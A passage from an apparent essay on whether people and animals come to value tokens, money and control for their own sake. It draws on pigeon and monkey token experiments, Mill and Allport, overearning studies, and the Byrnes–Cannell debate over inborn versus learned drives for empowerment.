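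White tokens also required one extra peck, to choose between food and water. This matters little at a price of 500 pecks, but when two tokens have the same price and buy the same thing, the white one is always slightly worse. The traveller in the earlier example preferred the coin despite a similar handicap, because she stored one average value across all her needs. The pigeons chose more like a learner that keeps separate values for when it is hungry and when it is thirsty.

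Even the ranking depended on how the researchers measured it. When the work required for a reward rose after every reward within a single session, the point at which birds gave up did not differ reliably between the three tokens. Tan and Hackenberg suggest that there may be no single quantity that all such measures reflect, so anyone who says one token is "worth more" than another needs to say how the animal could earn it and what else was available.

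Andrade et al. (2017), who extended the pigeon experiments, still described research on general tokens as being in its infancy. *Token reinforcement* (Hackenberg, 2018) reviews findings across many species and settings and also points out gaps. Studies have firmly established that animals will work for tokens and that what the tokens buy affects how hard they work. Experiments with a small number of pigeons and only two needs give some support to the idea that a token gains extra power by being useful for many things.

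### Is a token a reward or a running total?

A pigeon might peck for the next lamp because lamps have become rewarding, or because a row of lamps signals how much food is coming. Psychologists disagree about whether conditioned reinforcers in general are rewards in their own right or signposts that guide an animal towards the real reward.

DeFulio and colleagues came close to testing this when they made pigeons work harder to open an exchange. The pigeons saved more tokens before each exchange, much as people make fewer trips to a distant shop and buy more each time. In some sessions the researchers then left the lamps off. Each peck still earned a credit and made a brief tone, but the birds saved much less before opening an exchange.

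A bird that can't see the lamps it has accumulated may exchange them early because it has lost count, or because each new lamp had been a small reward that it no longer gets. The result shows that the lamps mattered, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Tan and Hackenberg cite a 2015 experiment by Bullock and Hackenberg that tried to separate these functions in pigeons. Tokens that the pigeons' behaviour produced strengthened that behaviour. Tokens that signalled when pecking would be rewarded guided the pecking, and tokens that merely came before an exchange still provoked a response, even though the exchange did not depend on pecking. The same token, a lamp, could therefore serve any of these functions, depending on how the experimenters used it.

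Researchers who study monkeys' brains have begun to use tokens partly because an experimenter can take them away, unlike juice that a monkey has swallowed. *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes* describes tasks in which a correct choice earns a token, shown as a green circle over the object the monkey touched. The circle then fills a place in a bar at the top of the screen, and the monkey gets water only when the bar is full. The monkey can therefore learn immediately that it chose well, long before it gets anything to drink. In one of the tasks, it can also lose tokens.

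In *Behavioral and Neural Changes after Gains and Losses of Conditioned Reinforcers* (2009), Seo and Lee recorded from neurons while monkeys played a competitive game for tokens that earned them juice. The monkeys were more likely to repeat a choice after gaining a token and less likely to after losing one. The activity of many neurons in the frontal part of the brain depended on whether the monkey had gained or lost a token.

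The activity of these neurons cannot show whether a token is a reward or a count, because winning a token also brings the juice closer. Under the learning rule, the two are compatible, since a token's learned value is itself an estimate of the juice to come. Telling them apart would require a devaluation test, in which a full bar no longer brought juice.

### How children come to want money

Unlike pigeons, children can be told what money is for, and they spend years watching adults pay for things before buying anything themselves. This makes it much harder to find out how they come to want money.

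Children seem to want money before they understand it. Natural History remarks that many four-year-olds who clamour for a nickel are happy with a penny. This is an anecdote, but it fits research on what children know about money. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Berti and Bombi interviewed Italian children aged about three to eight and found that understanding came in steps. The youngest did not know that people have to pay for things. Older children knew this but thought that any coin would buy anything. Children later realised that some coins are not enough, and only after that learned to match money to prices and understand change.

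A child who is happy with a penny can't have worked out what a nickel would buy, so the wish for money doesn't come from detailed reasoning about prices. The child may have exchanged coins for sweets, and any coin would have worked because a parent made up the difference in price. Or the child may have seen that adults look after money carefully, as Brosnan and de Waal's capuchins learned a preference from another monkey. A parent may also have told the child that money is good to have.

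The order in which these abilities appear therefore does not show which kind of learning produced them. Better evidence would come from children of the same age who differ in how often they have bought things for themselves. If buying experience matters, the children who have bought things more often should want money more, after accounting for what each child has been told about it. Children who have only heard explanations should also give up a currency more easily than children who have used it when an adult explains that it no longer works.

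A child who saves gives up something now for a benefit that may be weeks away. Velt's refusal to hold his chips for an hour suggests that this is hard to learn from results. Adults often encourage saving with praise, a money box or a rule about pocket money. A child may then put coins in the box to please a parent, well before buying anything with savings. The coins would have gained value from approval as well as from purchases.

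Schools have often run something like Wolfe's experiment in classroom token economies, where pupils earn tokens for good behaviour and later exchange them for treats or privileges. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* reports that meta-analyses, which combine many studies, have found large average effects in both ordinary and special education. But an evaluation of the research found the studies' methods too weak to call token economies a best practice, and a review of 96 published studies found that only 18 described the whole procedure well enough for others to repeat it.

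These results show that children will work for a newly invented kind of money. They are weaker evidence of how the tokens gain value, since a teacher normally begins by explaining what the tokens will buy, and a pupil who has heard this can want them before ever exchanging one. To find out what experience adds, a researcher could compare how much pupils want the tokens on the first morning and after months of exchanges, then see which pupils still want them once the class shop has closed.

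### What brain scans of money can show

Much of what researchers know about reward in the human brain comes from experiments with money, largely for practical reasons. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* explains that an experimenter can make a sum of money larger or smaller, deliver it at an exact moment and take it away. Experimenters therefore often use money in place of rewards such as food, assuming that the brain treats them alike. The review cites evidence that the brain represents the value of both in a common "neural currency".

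In 2013 Sescousse and colleagues combined 87 imaging studies of people who received money, food or erotic images. All three rewards activated a shared set of brain regions, including the ventral striatum, a deep area that receives much of the brain's dopamine, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes.

*Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that Sescousse and colleagues also found differences between rewards. Money tended to activate the front-most part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while food activated part of the insula, a region folded into the side of the brain. This fits Haber and Knutson's earlier suggestion that abstract rewards involve areas further forward than tastes and smells do. According to the review, both ideas need more evidence.

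The overlap doesn't show that the brain has come to treat money as a reward like food, because money wanted purely as a means should produce the same overlap. The dopamine neurons described earlier came to respond to a light that predicted juice, and nobody would say that the monkeys wanted the light for its own sake. Winning ten dollars should have the same effect on someone who is thinking only of dinner. Jauhar, Fortea and colleagues (2021), in *Brain activations associated with anticipation and delivery of monetary reward*, restricted their meta-analysis to experiments in which a definite cue came before the money, so that they could look at both expecting money and receiving it. This helps to separate a prediction from its result but can't separate a means from an end, because a person who wants money only for dinner also expects it and is pleased to get it.

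Activity in the same brain region can also reflect different processes. *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* reports that naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors, reduced people's response to erotic images in several regions that also respond to money, including the ventral striatum. The drug had no significant effect when people won money, though the experiment could have missed a small one. This gives some reason to think that opioid signalling matters less for winning money than for enjoying erotic images.

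A devaluation test is more direct. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* describes a comparison between money and chocolate milk, and concludes that devaluation affects people's motivation to get food but not to get money. On a quick reading, this might suggest that people want money regardless of what they can do with it.

The comparison does not test food and money on equal terms. Experimenters usually devalue a food by letting people have as much of it as they want, but someone who has had enough chocolate milk can still spend money on rent. Skinner expected any general token to keep its value when appetites change, and this can happen without people being attached to the money itself. To devalue money in the same sense, an experimenter would have to stop it from buying anything, but volunteers in a scanner can usually take their winnings home and spend them.

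## Do people come to want money for its own sake?

Misers seem to be better subjects than brain-scan volunteers for studying whether people want money for its own sake, because misers keep money they never mean to spend. Philosophers were drawing conclusions from misers two centuries before John Wolfe studied chimpanzees using poker chips.

John Gay, an English clergyman and philosopher, argued in a 1731 essay that people can come to want money for its own sake. According to Gay, we first like a thing because we notice that it brings us something good. The thought of it and the thought of pleasure then occur together so often that one always calls up the other, and this link can outlast our memory of what created it. Gay pointed to people who at first want money for what it can buy but later make having it their ultimate aim, with no thought of using it. His main subject was morality, and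 he applied the same idea there. Lustila (2018), in *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, explains that Gay thought people develop benevolent motives by associating other people's happiness with their own.

In *Observations on Man* (1749), the physician David Hartley built a general theory of the mind on association. He credited Gay with the original idea, according to the encyclopedia entry *Gay, John (1699–1745)*.

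The best-known claim that people come to want money for its own sake is in the fourth chapter of John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, since it is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people want to have it more than they want to use it, and this wish can keep growing as their desire for the things it buys declines. Mill concluded that for these people money has changed from a means to happiness into a part of it. He used the example to defend his view that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. Critics could object that some people also desire virtue as an end, and Mill answered that virtue can become part of a person's happiness just as money can.

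In 1752, the essayist Samuel Johnson thought that people mostly want riches "for the sake of power, influence, and esteem", or in some cases for sensual pleasure, and that only "narrow understandings" mistake the means for the end. If he was right, most people who seem to love money for its own sake want something else that it still gets them.

### Allport's sailor

The American psychologist Gordon Allport gave the old idea its modern name, functional autonomy. Most theories of motivation in his day traced every adult want to a few instincts or needs that everyone shares. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them, just as a grown tree no longer feeds on the seed it came from.

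Allport gives the example of a man who went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker. He no longer needs the sea, but he longs for it more than ever. In another example, a businessman who has been financially secure for years works until he is ill. In a third, a miser who learned thrift when he was poor becomes more miserly with age, although he is no longer poor.

Allport also cited experiments. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when full. Other rats kept taking a long, difficult path for some time after they had learned a short one. Another experimenter twice put an irritating liquid on rats' ears. A month after the study began, the ears looked healthy under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them far more than untreated rats. Factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept up the pace when the bonus ended.

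Critics doubted that these motives had become independent. The psychologist David McClelland argued in 1942 that Allport might be describing slow extinction, in which a motive is fading but nobody has waited long enough to see it disappear. Allport's animal evidence is open to this objection. The rats used the long path only for a time, and Allport admitted that the ear study didn't establish whether the habit was permanent. Animals rewarded only some of the time are also slow to give up when the rewards stop, and few human activities are rewarded every time.

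Observers may also have overlooked a reward that still sustains the motive. The banker may miss the friends he had at sea, or being young. The businessman may get respect at the office that he doesn't get at home.

Allport had a partial answer to the first objection. He described wants that grow stronger over the years, which a motive that is dying out should not do. In *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961), he also separated repetitive habits and addictions from the interests and values that make up a person's sense of who they are. Slow extinction explains a rat's habits much better than it explains a musician's lifelong love of music. The objection about hidden payoffs is harder to answer because critics can always propose another payoff, though that also makes their claim hard to test.

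The learning rule described earlier suggests that misers are a poor test of either view, because they never try to spend their money and so never find that it fails to buy anything. The earlier example of the rat that valued its token at 0.875, with a step size of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, shows how much this matters. If the rat tries to exchange the token and gets nothing, the token loses half its value. If the rat keeps the token, each step leads only to another step of holding it. The error is then 0.9 × 0.875 − 0.875, or about −0.09, and the token loses only 5 percent of its value per step. It would take 14 steps of holding to lower the token's value as much as one failed exchange. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would take about 140.

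Hoarding therefore keeps people from having the experience that would correct the value they have learned to place on money, and an occasional successful purchase would restore any of that value that had faded. A miser could love money all his life even if that love still depended on what money buys.

### Money as a tool and as a drug

Lea and Webley divide explanations of the desire for money into two groups, which they call Tool Theory and Drug Theory. Under Tool Theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things. Under Drug Theory, money affects people the way some natural incentive does, but doesn't provide the benefit that led people to evolve a taste for that incentive.

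Lea and Webley use the word "drug" very broadly. Saccharin is a drug in this sense because it tastes sweet without being nutritious. A striped knitting needle is a drug for herring gull chicks, which beg from it as they would from a parent. An erotic story arouses people because they understand the words, which don't resemble anything they could have an inborn response to. Lea and Webley call such a story a "cognitive drug", and they think money is one too.

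Lea and Webley agree that money is a tool, but they list behaviour that its usefulness doesn't seem to explain. Children overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. Britain adopted decimal currency in 1971, and a decade of rapid inflation followed. British people then remembered the old coins as larger than identical coins with decimal names. People also suffer from "money illusion", responding partly to the face value of a sum and not only to what it will buy.

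People can also be emotional about the form money takes. When a coin replaced the British pound note in 1983, the press was very hostile, and an experiment found that people spent the coins faster than the notes. Young British adults thought it inappropriate to give their mothers money as a present, although a mother could use it to buy exactly what she wanted. A book token was often more acceptable than cash.

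Most of this is weak evidence that people want money for its own sake. Remembering a coin as large does not mean wanting it, and the rule about mothers makes money less welcome than something less useful. Lea and Webley concede that critics could see the list as a mix of marginal phenomena with separate explanations.

Money illusion is more relevant because it separates the appeal of money from what money can buy. But a learned value would also cause this illusion. Someone who has found for decades that larger sums buy more may be delighted by a 5 percent raise, even when prices have risen by 6 percent. She may not realise she is worse off until she does the calculation.

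Lea and Webley have no separate category for a learned want for money itself. They class Skinner's and Allport's theories as Drug Theories, along with Freud's proposal that an interest in coins replaces the infant's interest in faeces. But saccharin still tastes sweet no matter how often people eat it without getting energy, whereas a learned value should fade if money repeatedly fails to buy things. We need to distinguish these cases to say whether anyone wants money for its own sake.

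The psychiatrist George Ainslie agrees that money has an emotional value beyond what it buys. But in *What good are facts* (2006), he sees no need to explain that value by the instincts Lea and Webley propose, one for trading and one for playing with objects. Neither instinct would explain why coins look larger than they are or why people dislike new coins.

According to Ainslie, people can make themselves feel good by daydreaming, but feelings they can have whenever they like soon weaken. To keep the feelings strong, people tie them to events that are rare and hard to bring about, such as a sporting victory or finding an item for a collection. Money suits this purpose because it is so useful that everyone competes for it. Ainslie notes that gambling for money is more exciting than gambling for points, even for people who gamble only for fun. Several of his acquaintances admitted that they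 were tempted to drive further for cheap petrol than the savings justified, because they enjoyed winning. They would not have been tempted if the trip hadn't at least appeared to save them money.

If Ainslie is right, people's enjoyment of getting money depends on its usefulness, even though they aren't thinking about what they will buy. A currency that becomes worthless should stop being exciting, perhaps after a delay. A perfectly predictable salary should also lose its excitement, although it buys as much as ever. Ordinary learning would have the same effect, since a fully expected reward produces no prediction error, so the salary prediction doesn't help us choose between the two accounts.

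In *Money*, their 2006 reply to Ainslie and other commentators, Lea and Webley continued to argue that money is both a tool and a drug.

### Earning more chocolate than you can eat

It is hard to tell whether someone has earned too much money, because money can be saved and nobody knows what they will need later. In *Overearning* (2013), the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee and three colleagues avoided this problem by having people work for chocolates that they had only a few minutes to eat.

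Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes the first experiment. Participants listened to pleasant piano music at a computer. They could press a key to interrupt it with a short, unpleasant noise like wood being sawn, which stood in for work. Some earned a chocolate for every 20 noises, and others for every 120. They knew from the start that they could not take leftovers with them. According to the method section quoted in Bownds (2013), the earning and eating phases lasted five minutes each, and the computer showed participants how many chocolates they had earned.

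The high earners earned an average of 10.7 chocolates and ate 4.3. The researchers also described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, the favoured answer was four, which was more than the 2.5 that the low earners earned.

Hsee and colleagues concluded that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough, and so do about the same amount of work whatever the pay. The averages fit this only roughly, since they imply about 215 noises for the high earners and 300 for the low earners. But if everyone had aimed for four chocolates, the high earners would have needed only 80 noises and the low earners 480. The low earners may not have been able to reach 480, which would have taken more than three noises every two seconds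 for five minutes.

In a second experiment, participants earned jokes, and this time had to consume all they earned. All the jokes appeared on a screen within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had no time to enjoy them. The best number of jokes averaged 6.6, but participants earned 11.3 on average. When the experimenters asked participants beforehand how many jokes they wanted, the participants earned only 6.9 on average and were happier at the end.

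Another experiment checked whether people simply liked the work. Participants earned a chocolate for every 10 noises they listened to. After 12 chocolates, some saw a message that they had reached the limit, though they could still listen to the noise. Those participants worked less than the people without a limit, listened to more music and reported feeling happier.

These results suggest that people can accumulate useless things without wanting them for their own sake. Someone with a terminal goal of owning as many jokes as possible would have no reason to stop at seven just because an experimenter had asked a question. A limit would also be unlikely to make such a person happier. The participants seem to have kept going because nothing prompted them to consider when to stop.

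Later researchers found the same effect in two laboratory studies with real rewards, reported in *When enough is not enough* (2020). The first tested 153 people. The second tested 185 and later retested 133 of them. Those 133 overearned less the second time, apparently because they had learned from the experience, but they did not stop completely.

Greedier people overearned more in both studies. A follow-up survey of 297 people suggested that greedier people did this because they thought pursuing wealth was more important, not because they minded the work less. Thoughtlessness may therefore not fully explain overearning in everyone. Hsee does not claim that the chocolate results apply directly to real life, and he hopes other researchers will run field studies.

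### Working for points

In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) studied how people's choices change when a medium comes between their work and their reward. A medium, such as points or money, has no value of its own.

AcaWiki's summary of *Medium maximization* describes the main experiment. Students chose between working six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose vanilla, generally the more popular flavour. Other students could earn 60 points for six minutes of work or 100 points for seven. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla or 100 for pistachio. The choice was effectively the same, but more than half of these students chose the longer task and got pistachio.

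Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage. A hundred points look better than 60, even to someone who would rather eat vanilla. They also describe two other illusions that a medium can create:

- An illusion of certainty can arise when people are sure to earn the medium but can't be sure what it will get them. An example would be a job that always pays in raffle tickets.
- An illusion of linearity can arise when the medium grows steadily with effort but the final reward does not. Someone might work a tenth hour for the same number of points as the first, although those points improve the prize much less.

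The paper includes three further studies with similar effects, according to AcaWiki's summary. Independent replications are hard to find, so this result is less secure than the one about chocolate.

The students had never exchanged these points for anything, so the points can't have gained value through experience. The students may instead have learned from money, school marks and games that a higher number is usually better, and applied that lesson to the points. The traveller who preferred a coin to bread made a similar mistake, because she relied on what was usually best even when she knew what she needed. But if pistachio required more points, the students could also have inferred that it was the better ice cream.

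Even if points did bias the students' choices, that wouldn't show that the students wanted points for their own sake. A simple test would be to let them keep their points instead of exchanging them for a gallon of ice cream, and it seems unlikely that many would keep the points.

### Why else would people keep earning?

People who go on earning money that they will probably never use may have several ordinary reasons for doing so.

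One explanation is insurance. A woman of 70 may have more money than she expects to spend, but she could live to 100 and need years of expensive care. Her caution is reasonable even if she dies at 75 with most of her savings untouched and her neighbours think she was a miser. Insurance can explain a good deal of what looks like hoarding, because money is useful even in emergencies nobody can foresee. But it can't explain why people earn chocolates they will have to leave behind, and it is an implausible reason to add to a fortune that no emergency could use up.

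Status is a better explanation of very large fortunes. Even a very rich person can usually find someone richer to overtake, so another billion can still be a means to higher status. Lea and Webley note that people often talk about one another's status in terms of exact sums of money. They think an expanded Tool Theory can explain this by treating money as a tool for gaining and judging status. But status is a poor explanation of overearning in the laboratory, because each participant worked alone for chocolates that nobody else would see.

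Someone might also keep working out of habit, without necessarily wanting the money. Suppose Allport's businessman could earn the same amount without going to the office. If he wanted the money, he should be glad to stay at home, so if he went in anyway, he would probably be acting from habit or love of the work.

Finally, people may not have thought about how much is enough. The experiment with jokes is good evidence for this explanation, because a single question removed nearly all the excess. A question may not do as much for someone who has spent 30 years building a company.

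We could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Why someone keeps earning | What should make them earn less |
|---|---|
| Insurance | A guarantee that the state will meet any future need |
| Status | Nobody else being able to find out what they earn |
| Habit | A long interruption to their routine |
| Failure to think ahead | Having to decide how much they want before they start |
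| Wanting money for itself | None of these |

We would have to rule out all these reasons before concluding that someone wants money for itself. Nobody could run all the tests on the same person, and one person may have several of the reasons. Allport's examples rule out very few of them. The chocolate experiments rule out insurance and status, but their results suggest that participants failed to think ahead.

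### What would count as wanting money for itself?

Wanting money with no purchase in mind isn't enough to show that someone wants it for its own sake. People who are pleased to find a banknote in an old coat seldom think about what money is for, but they may still value it only for what it can buy.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder offers a more precise criterion in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). People tend to pursue what they desire, to feel pleased when they get it and to treat it as a reward. Schroeder argues that only treating it as a reward constitutes desire. On his account, a person desires something for itself when their brain represents it as a reward, so that representing it as obtained contributes to the brain's learning signal. By this criterion, a miser wants money for itself if getting more of it makes him more likely to repeat whatever he did to get it, as a sweet taste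 does for a child.

This is tricky to apply to money, because learned values also contribute to the learning signal. The rat's token brought no reward of its own, but its learned value was enough to teach the rat to press the lever. If any contribution to the signal counts, the rat wanted tokens for their own sake, and anyone who has ever been pleased to be paid wants money for its own sake. The answer to the question is then easily yes, but it isn't very interesting.

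A stricter version of the claim would require money to be a reward in its own right, as coins were for the traveller with the built-in reward, who still valued them years after the shops had closed. Ordinary learning alone would not turn a liking for money into such a reward, and none of the evidence so far shows that this change happens.

Some wants fall between a mere means and a reward in its own right, because they feel final but still change when they stop bringing results. Strong players of the board game Go often call moves beautiful or ugly, and they don't seem to be calculating how much each move will help them win. For many years, professionals considered one early invasion of the corner crude, but they began to play it themselves after the program AlphaGo and its successors won games with it. A sense of beauty that changes with results in this way depends partly on winning, even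 though players haven't worked it out as a means to win.

A love of money could be similar. Someone might enjoy watching her savings grow without planning to spend them, which fits Mill's description of money as part of happiness. But if money could no longer buy anything, she might lose that enjoyment within a year. We could test how much the want itself matters to her by offering her a pill that would end it, with a guarantee that she would always have everything money could have bought her. She has no reason to refuse if money is only a means for her, but she should refuse if having money is one of her final aims, because she would no longer pursue it after taking the pill. Someone whose want falls between the two might hesitate, or might not much care.

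Collapsed currencies come closest to a real test of whether people want money for its own sake. Lea and Webley report that people lose interest very quickly when a currency loses its value, although many anecdotes describe people keeping old notes. Decades of high inflation made people in parts of Latin America and Africa lose interest in acquiring their local money, but they still wanted dollars. When the rouble collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union, much of the Russian economy returned to barter for lack of an alternative. Central Europeans used dollars and Deutschmarks, which they could get more easily.

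The desire for a particular currency therefore follows its usefulness fairly closely. We can learn less from these cases about the desire for money in general, because people could usually transfer that desire to another currency. But even a miser who switches from roubles to dollars, and who may never intend to spend them, prefers dollars because other people will still accept them. His desire seems to be of the in-between kind, which feels final but still depends on money being useful to somebody.

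Wanting money for its own sake would not have to be a mistake, either. The philosopher Adrian Walsh (2006) objects that Lea and Webley's two theories leave no room for a rational attitude to money that isn't instrumental. For example, a woman might frame the first banknote she ever earned without wanting it for what it would buy or confusing a means with an end. But she wants that particular note for what it reminds her of, and another note would not serve that purpose.

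## Is the human wish for control learned or inborn?

Control is a harder case than money because evolution has had time to build in a wish for it. Animals have benefited from affecting their surroundings for as long as they have been able to move. But babies also get plenty of practice at affecting things, including their own fingers and their parents, so they could learn to like control much as Wolfe's chimpanzees learned to like poker chips.

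Jacob Cannell thinks people are born with one general drive for empowerment, the ability to bring about many different futures, and with curiosity, which is closely related. On this view, babies learn to control their limbs, then objects and then other people. People come to want status once they understand that others' opinions affect what they can do. Cannell accepts that hunger, thirst and sex are also inborn drives, but thinks they explain little of what people do because they are quickly satisfied.

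Steven Byrnes thinks people are born with many specific drives, including some for status and play, and that nobody is born wanting control in general. Some inborn tendencies happen to increase a person's control. For example, people with a quick temper may gain influence because others learn not to provoke them, but that isn't why they get angry. People later learn or work out that power helps with almost everything else they want.

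Another possibility is that people value control only because of its results, and would have no interest in it if it had never brought them food, comfort or company.

| | One general drive (Cannell) | Many specific drives (Byrnes) | Results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do babies seek control before it has been useful to them? | Yes, over anything they can affect | Only in the forms they have inherited | No |
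| Is the wish for status inborn? | No | Yes, at least in part | No |
| What if control never led to anything good? | People would still want it | People would still want status and play, but not control in general | People would stop wanting it |

Adults are poor subjects for testing these positions. They have found control useful for decades, so they should have learned to value it, whether or not they were born wanting it. If adult volunteers prefer control even when they gain nothing from it, all three positions can explain the result.

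### Why do some people care more about status?

Byrnes and Cannell roughly agree on how much is inborn. Byrnes guessed that a full description of the rewards built into people would take thousands of lines of code, and Cannell called this reasonable. They disagree about which rewards are built in, and above all about whether status is one of them.

Byrnes is fairly sure that how strongly people want status depends on their genes, including their sex, and depends little on their family environment or intelligence. Byrnes argues that if people wanted status only because it is useful, genes should not make some people want it much more than others.

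Cannell replies that genes could affect status-seeking by changing the settings of a general learning system, without creating an inborn desire for status. For example, some children may inherit a system that gives more weight to curiosity and less to control.

This is a good reply, but it can be tested. If it is right, genes that strengthen a general drive for control should also strengthen the wish for other kinds of control, such as choosing one's own working hours. If some genes affected only the wish for status, that would be much better evidence for Byrnes.

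Cannell argues that because babies don't know how to control their limbs at birth, something must reward them for finding out. Cannell thinks this reward can't be specific to limbs. The position of an arm and a parent's beliefs are both hidden facts about the world that make a large difference to the baby, so the baby tries to control both. On this account, status is influence over what other people believe and do.

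This explains why a child would try to influence a parent. It is less clear that it explains the wish for admiration, because an anonymous official may have a great deal of influence and no fame, while a retired champion may have a great deal of fame and no influence. If status is only a form of control, people should prefer to be the official, unless they have learned to value fame because it usually brings influence.

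Neither writer has direct evidence from the brain. Byrnes doesn't know of any place in the brainstem or the hypothalamus, a small region that helps regulate hunger and other basic drives, where stimulation makes people feel they have high status. But Byrnes points out that other animals, including a bird called the Arabian babbler, compete for rank. This suggests that status-seeking doesn't require human culture, though a bird could still learn that high rank is useful.

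### Play-fighting

Many young animals play at fighting, which probably makes them better at real fights when they grow up. Byrnes argues that they can't have learned to do this from its results, because the benefit may be years away. They presumably don't reason that they ought to practise either, which leaves an inborn wish to play as the explanation.

Cannell answers that a drive for empowerment is useful because it can stand in for distant results. As evidence, Cannell describes a young dog and cat at home. At first the cat attacked about as often as the dog, but it nearly always lost and ended up pinned to the floor, where it could do very little. It learned to avoid this and now prefers to ambush the dog from places where it can escape.

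Byrnes objects that this explains how the cat plays but not why it plays at all. If the two animals are resting and have nothing to compete for, the cat could avoid being pinned by ignoring the dog. Animals also play-fight even if they have never seen a real fight, and they have special signals for it, such as the bow a dog uses to invite another to play. Both writers agree that animals need some separate reason to hold back their teeth and claws.

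Byrnes's position is more convincing, because a general drive to affect things would not explain why so many species seek out mock fights in particular. It might explain why a bored cat would seek out a dog rather than a cushion, since the dog responds more.

### Bats, babies and rats without a cortex

Newborn bats and newborn humans can't fly, so flapping their arms is of no immediate use to either. Yet Byrnes notes that bats flap constantly and babies never do, which is hard to explain if both have the same general drive. Byrnes assumed that bats would flap even if they grew up away from other bats, but had not checked.

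Cannell thinks bats flap and human babies flail because of their bodies, as long arms suit flapping and short ones suit flailing. Simulated agents that maximise their options learn to balance poles and walk, so a similar agent in a bat's body should learn to flap. Cannell also allows that bats may inherit some wiring that makes them try flapping.

The formula for empowerment counts any difference an agent can perceive, and a newborn bat can presumably feel its wings move, which gives Cannell's view some support. But the bat can feel its other movements too, so the general drive would explain the flapping only if flapping gave the bat more distinguishable results than the other things it could do.

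Byrnes and Cannell disagree in a similar way about walking. Byrnes points out that newborn babies make stepping movements long before they are strong enough to walk, and that babies are delighted when they first stand up. Cannell says that people clearly learn to walk and that a special drive for it is an unnecessary complication. Byrnes imagines two learners with identical bodies and the same general drive, one of which also gets a reward for standing. The learner with the extra reward should learn faster and more reliably, so we should expect evolution to have added such rewards. The simulations described earlier, in which rewards for useful steps helped agents with short lives, support this argument. However, the argument is also compatible with a general drive.

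Byrnes also cites experiments on rats that have lost their cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of a mammal's learning. These rats still play with one another and move around much as usual, so older parts of the brain must be enough for both. Cannell replies that rats depend on the cortex much less than people do and are born with many skills, while large primates have to learn most of theirs. The experiments are therefore good evidence that play is inborn in rats, but weak evidence about people.

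### Would a lock pick give you more options?

Byrnes's most general objection is that an animal can't tell what will give it more options without knowing what situations it will face. Suppose you are deciding in the morning whether to put a set of lock picks in your pocket. In a city they might get you through a locked door, but a police officer who searched you might also arrest you. On a remote mountain they would only be extra weight. You can't tell whether they will help unless you know where you will be in the afternoon, and a baby knows far less about its future than you do.

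Cannell replies that the brain estimates empowerment from whatever it knows at the time, so nobody needs to know everything. A newborn's estimates would be about moving its head and making sounds, not about adult life.

Byrnes accepts this but concludes from it that the extra options a behaviour gives an animal can explain the behaviour only if the animal has somehow come to expect them. A general drive can therefore explain why babies enjoy making things move, because they notice the effect at once. But it can't easily explain behaviour whose benefits come only years later, such as play-fighting.

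Another participant in the discussion imagined a button that would give you a hundred new ways to torture yourself. Like the trinket token in an earlier section, it would give you more options but none that you want. Cannell could answer that people also have an inborn dislike of pain.

### Do people like having a choice?

*Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2016) measured how much people like having a choice that makes a real difference. In the experiment, 24 students played imaginary slot machines that paid out blue, green or red tokens, each worth a sum of pretend money. At the start of each round, the students chose between two rooms with two machines each, then had to play six times in the room they had chosen.

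All four machines gave red tokens 30 percent of the time. The other 70 percent of the time, two of them gave green tokens and two gave blue. A room with two machines of the same type offered no real choice, but in a room with one of each type, the students could decide whether to get mostly blue or mostly green.

The researchers measured this difference with a quantity they call instrumental divergence:

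Divergence = H(average of the two machines) − average of H for each machine

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty, measured in bits, about which token will come out. Each machine has an entropy of 0.88 bits. In a room with two different machines, someone who plays both equally often gets a blue token 35 percent of the time, a green one 35 percent and a red one 30 percent. This mix has an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the divergence is 1.58 − 0.88 = 0.70 bits. In a room with two machines of the same type, the divergence is 0. For these machines, divergence equals the empowerment of a single play.

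In the most important rounds, blue and green tokens were worth the same, so every machine had the same average payout. The students still chose the room with different machines significantly more often than chance.

A second experiment, with 24 other students, tested whether the first group had just liked seeing more colours. A computer played in one of the two rooms, alternating between the machines so that both types of token appeared. When the computer was to play in the room with different machines, the students no longer preferred that room. They also preferred playing for themselves more strongly when both rooms had different machines than when neither did. The students apparently liked choices that made a difference more than they liked variety or pressing buttons.

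Cannell's general drive would produce this preference, but control was also useful in this game. The value of the tokens changed about every fourth round, always after the students had committed to a room. In a room where the machines differed from each other, they could switch to whichever machine was now better. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might have been weaker or absent if the values had stayed fixed.

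The students' choices don't show that they gave up money for control, although Mistry and Liljeholm also think they did. In some rounds, both machines in the room without a real choice paid $2.30 on average, while those in the other room paid $2.30 and $1.60. Mistry and Liljeholm value the second room at $1.95, the average of the two, but a student could play only the better machine there and earn as much as in the first room. In other rounds, both machines in the room without a real choice paid $1.60, so the other room was worth up to 70 cents more per play. Someone who cared only about money should therefore have been indifferent between the rooms in the first case and chosen the room with control in the second. The students' choices fit this pattern, so the experiment doesn't rule out the results-only view.

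Earlier experiments had compared having a choice with having none. Leotti and Delgado (2011) found that people preferred a cue that led to a choice over one that led to an option picked by a computer. The ventral striatum, which also responds to money, was more active when people expected to choose. As with money, this activity can't show whether the appeal of choice is inborn or learned. The dopamine that people release when they win a bet, which Cannell cites as a sign of the general drive, can't show this either.

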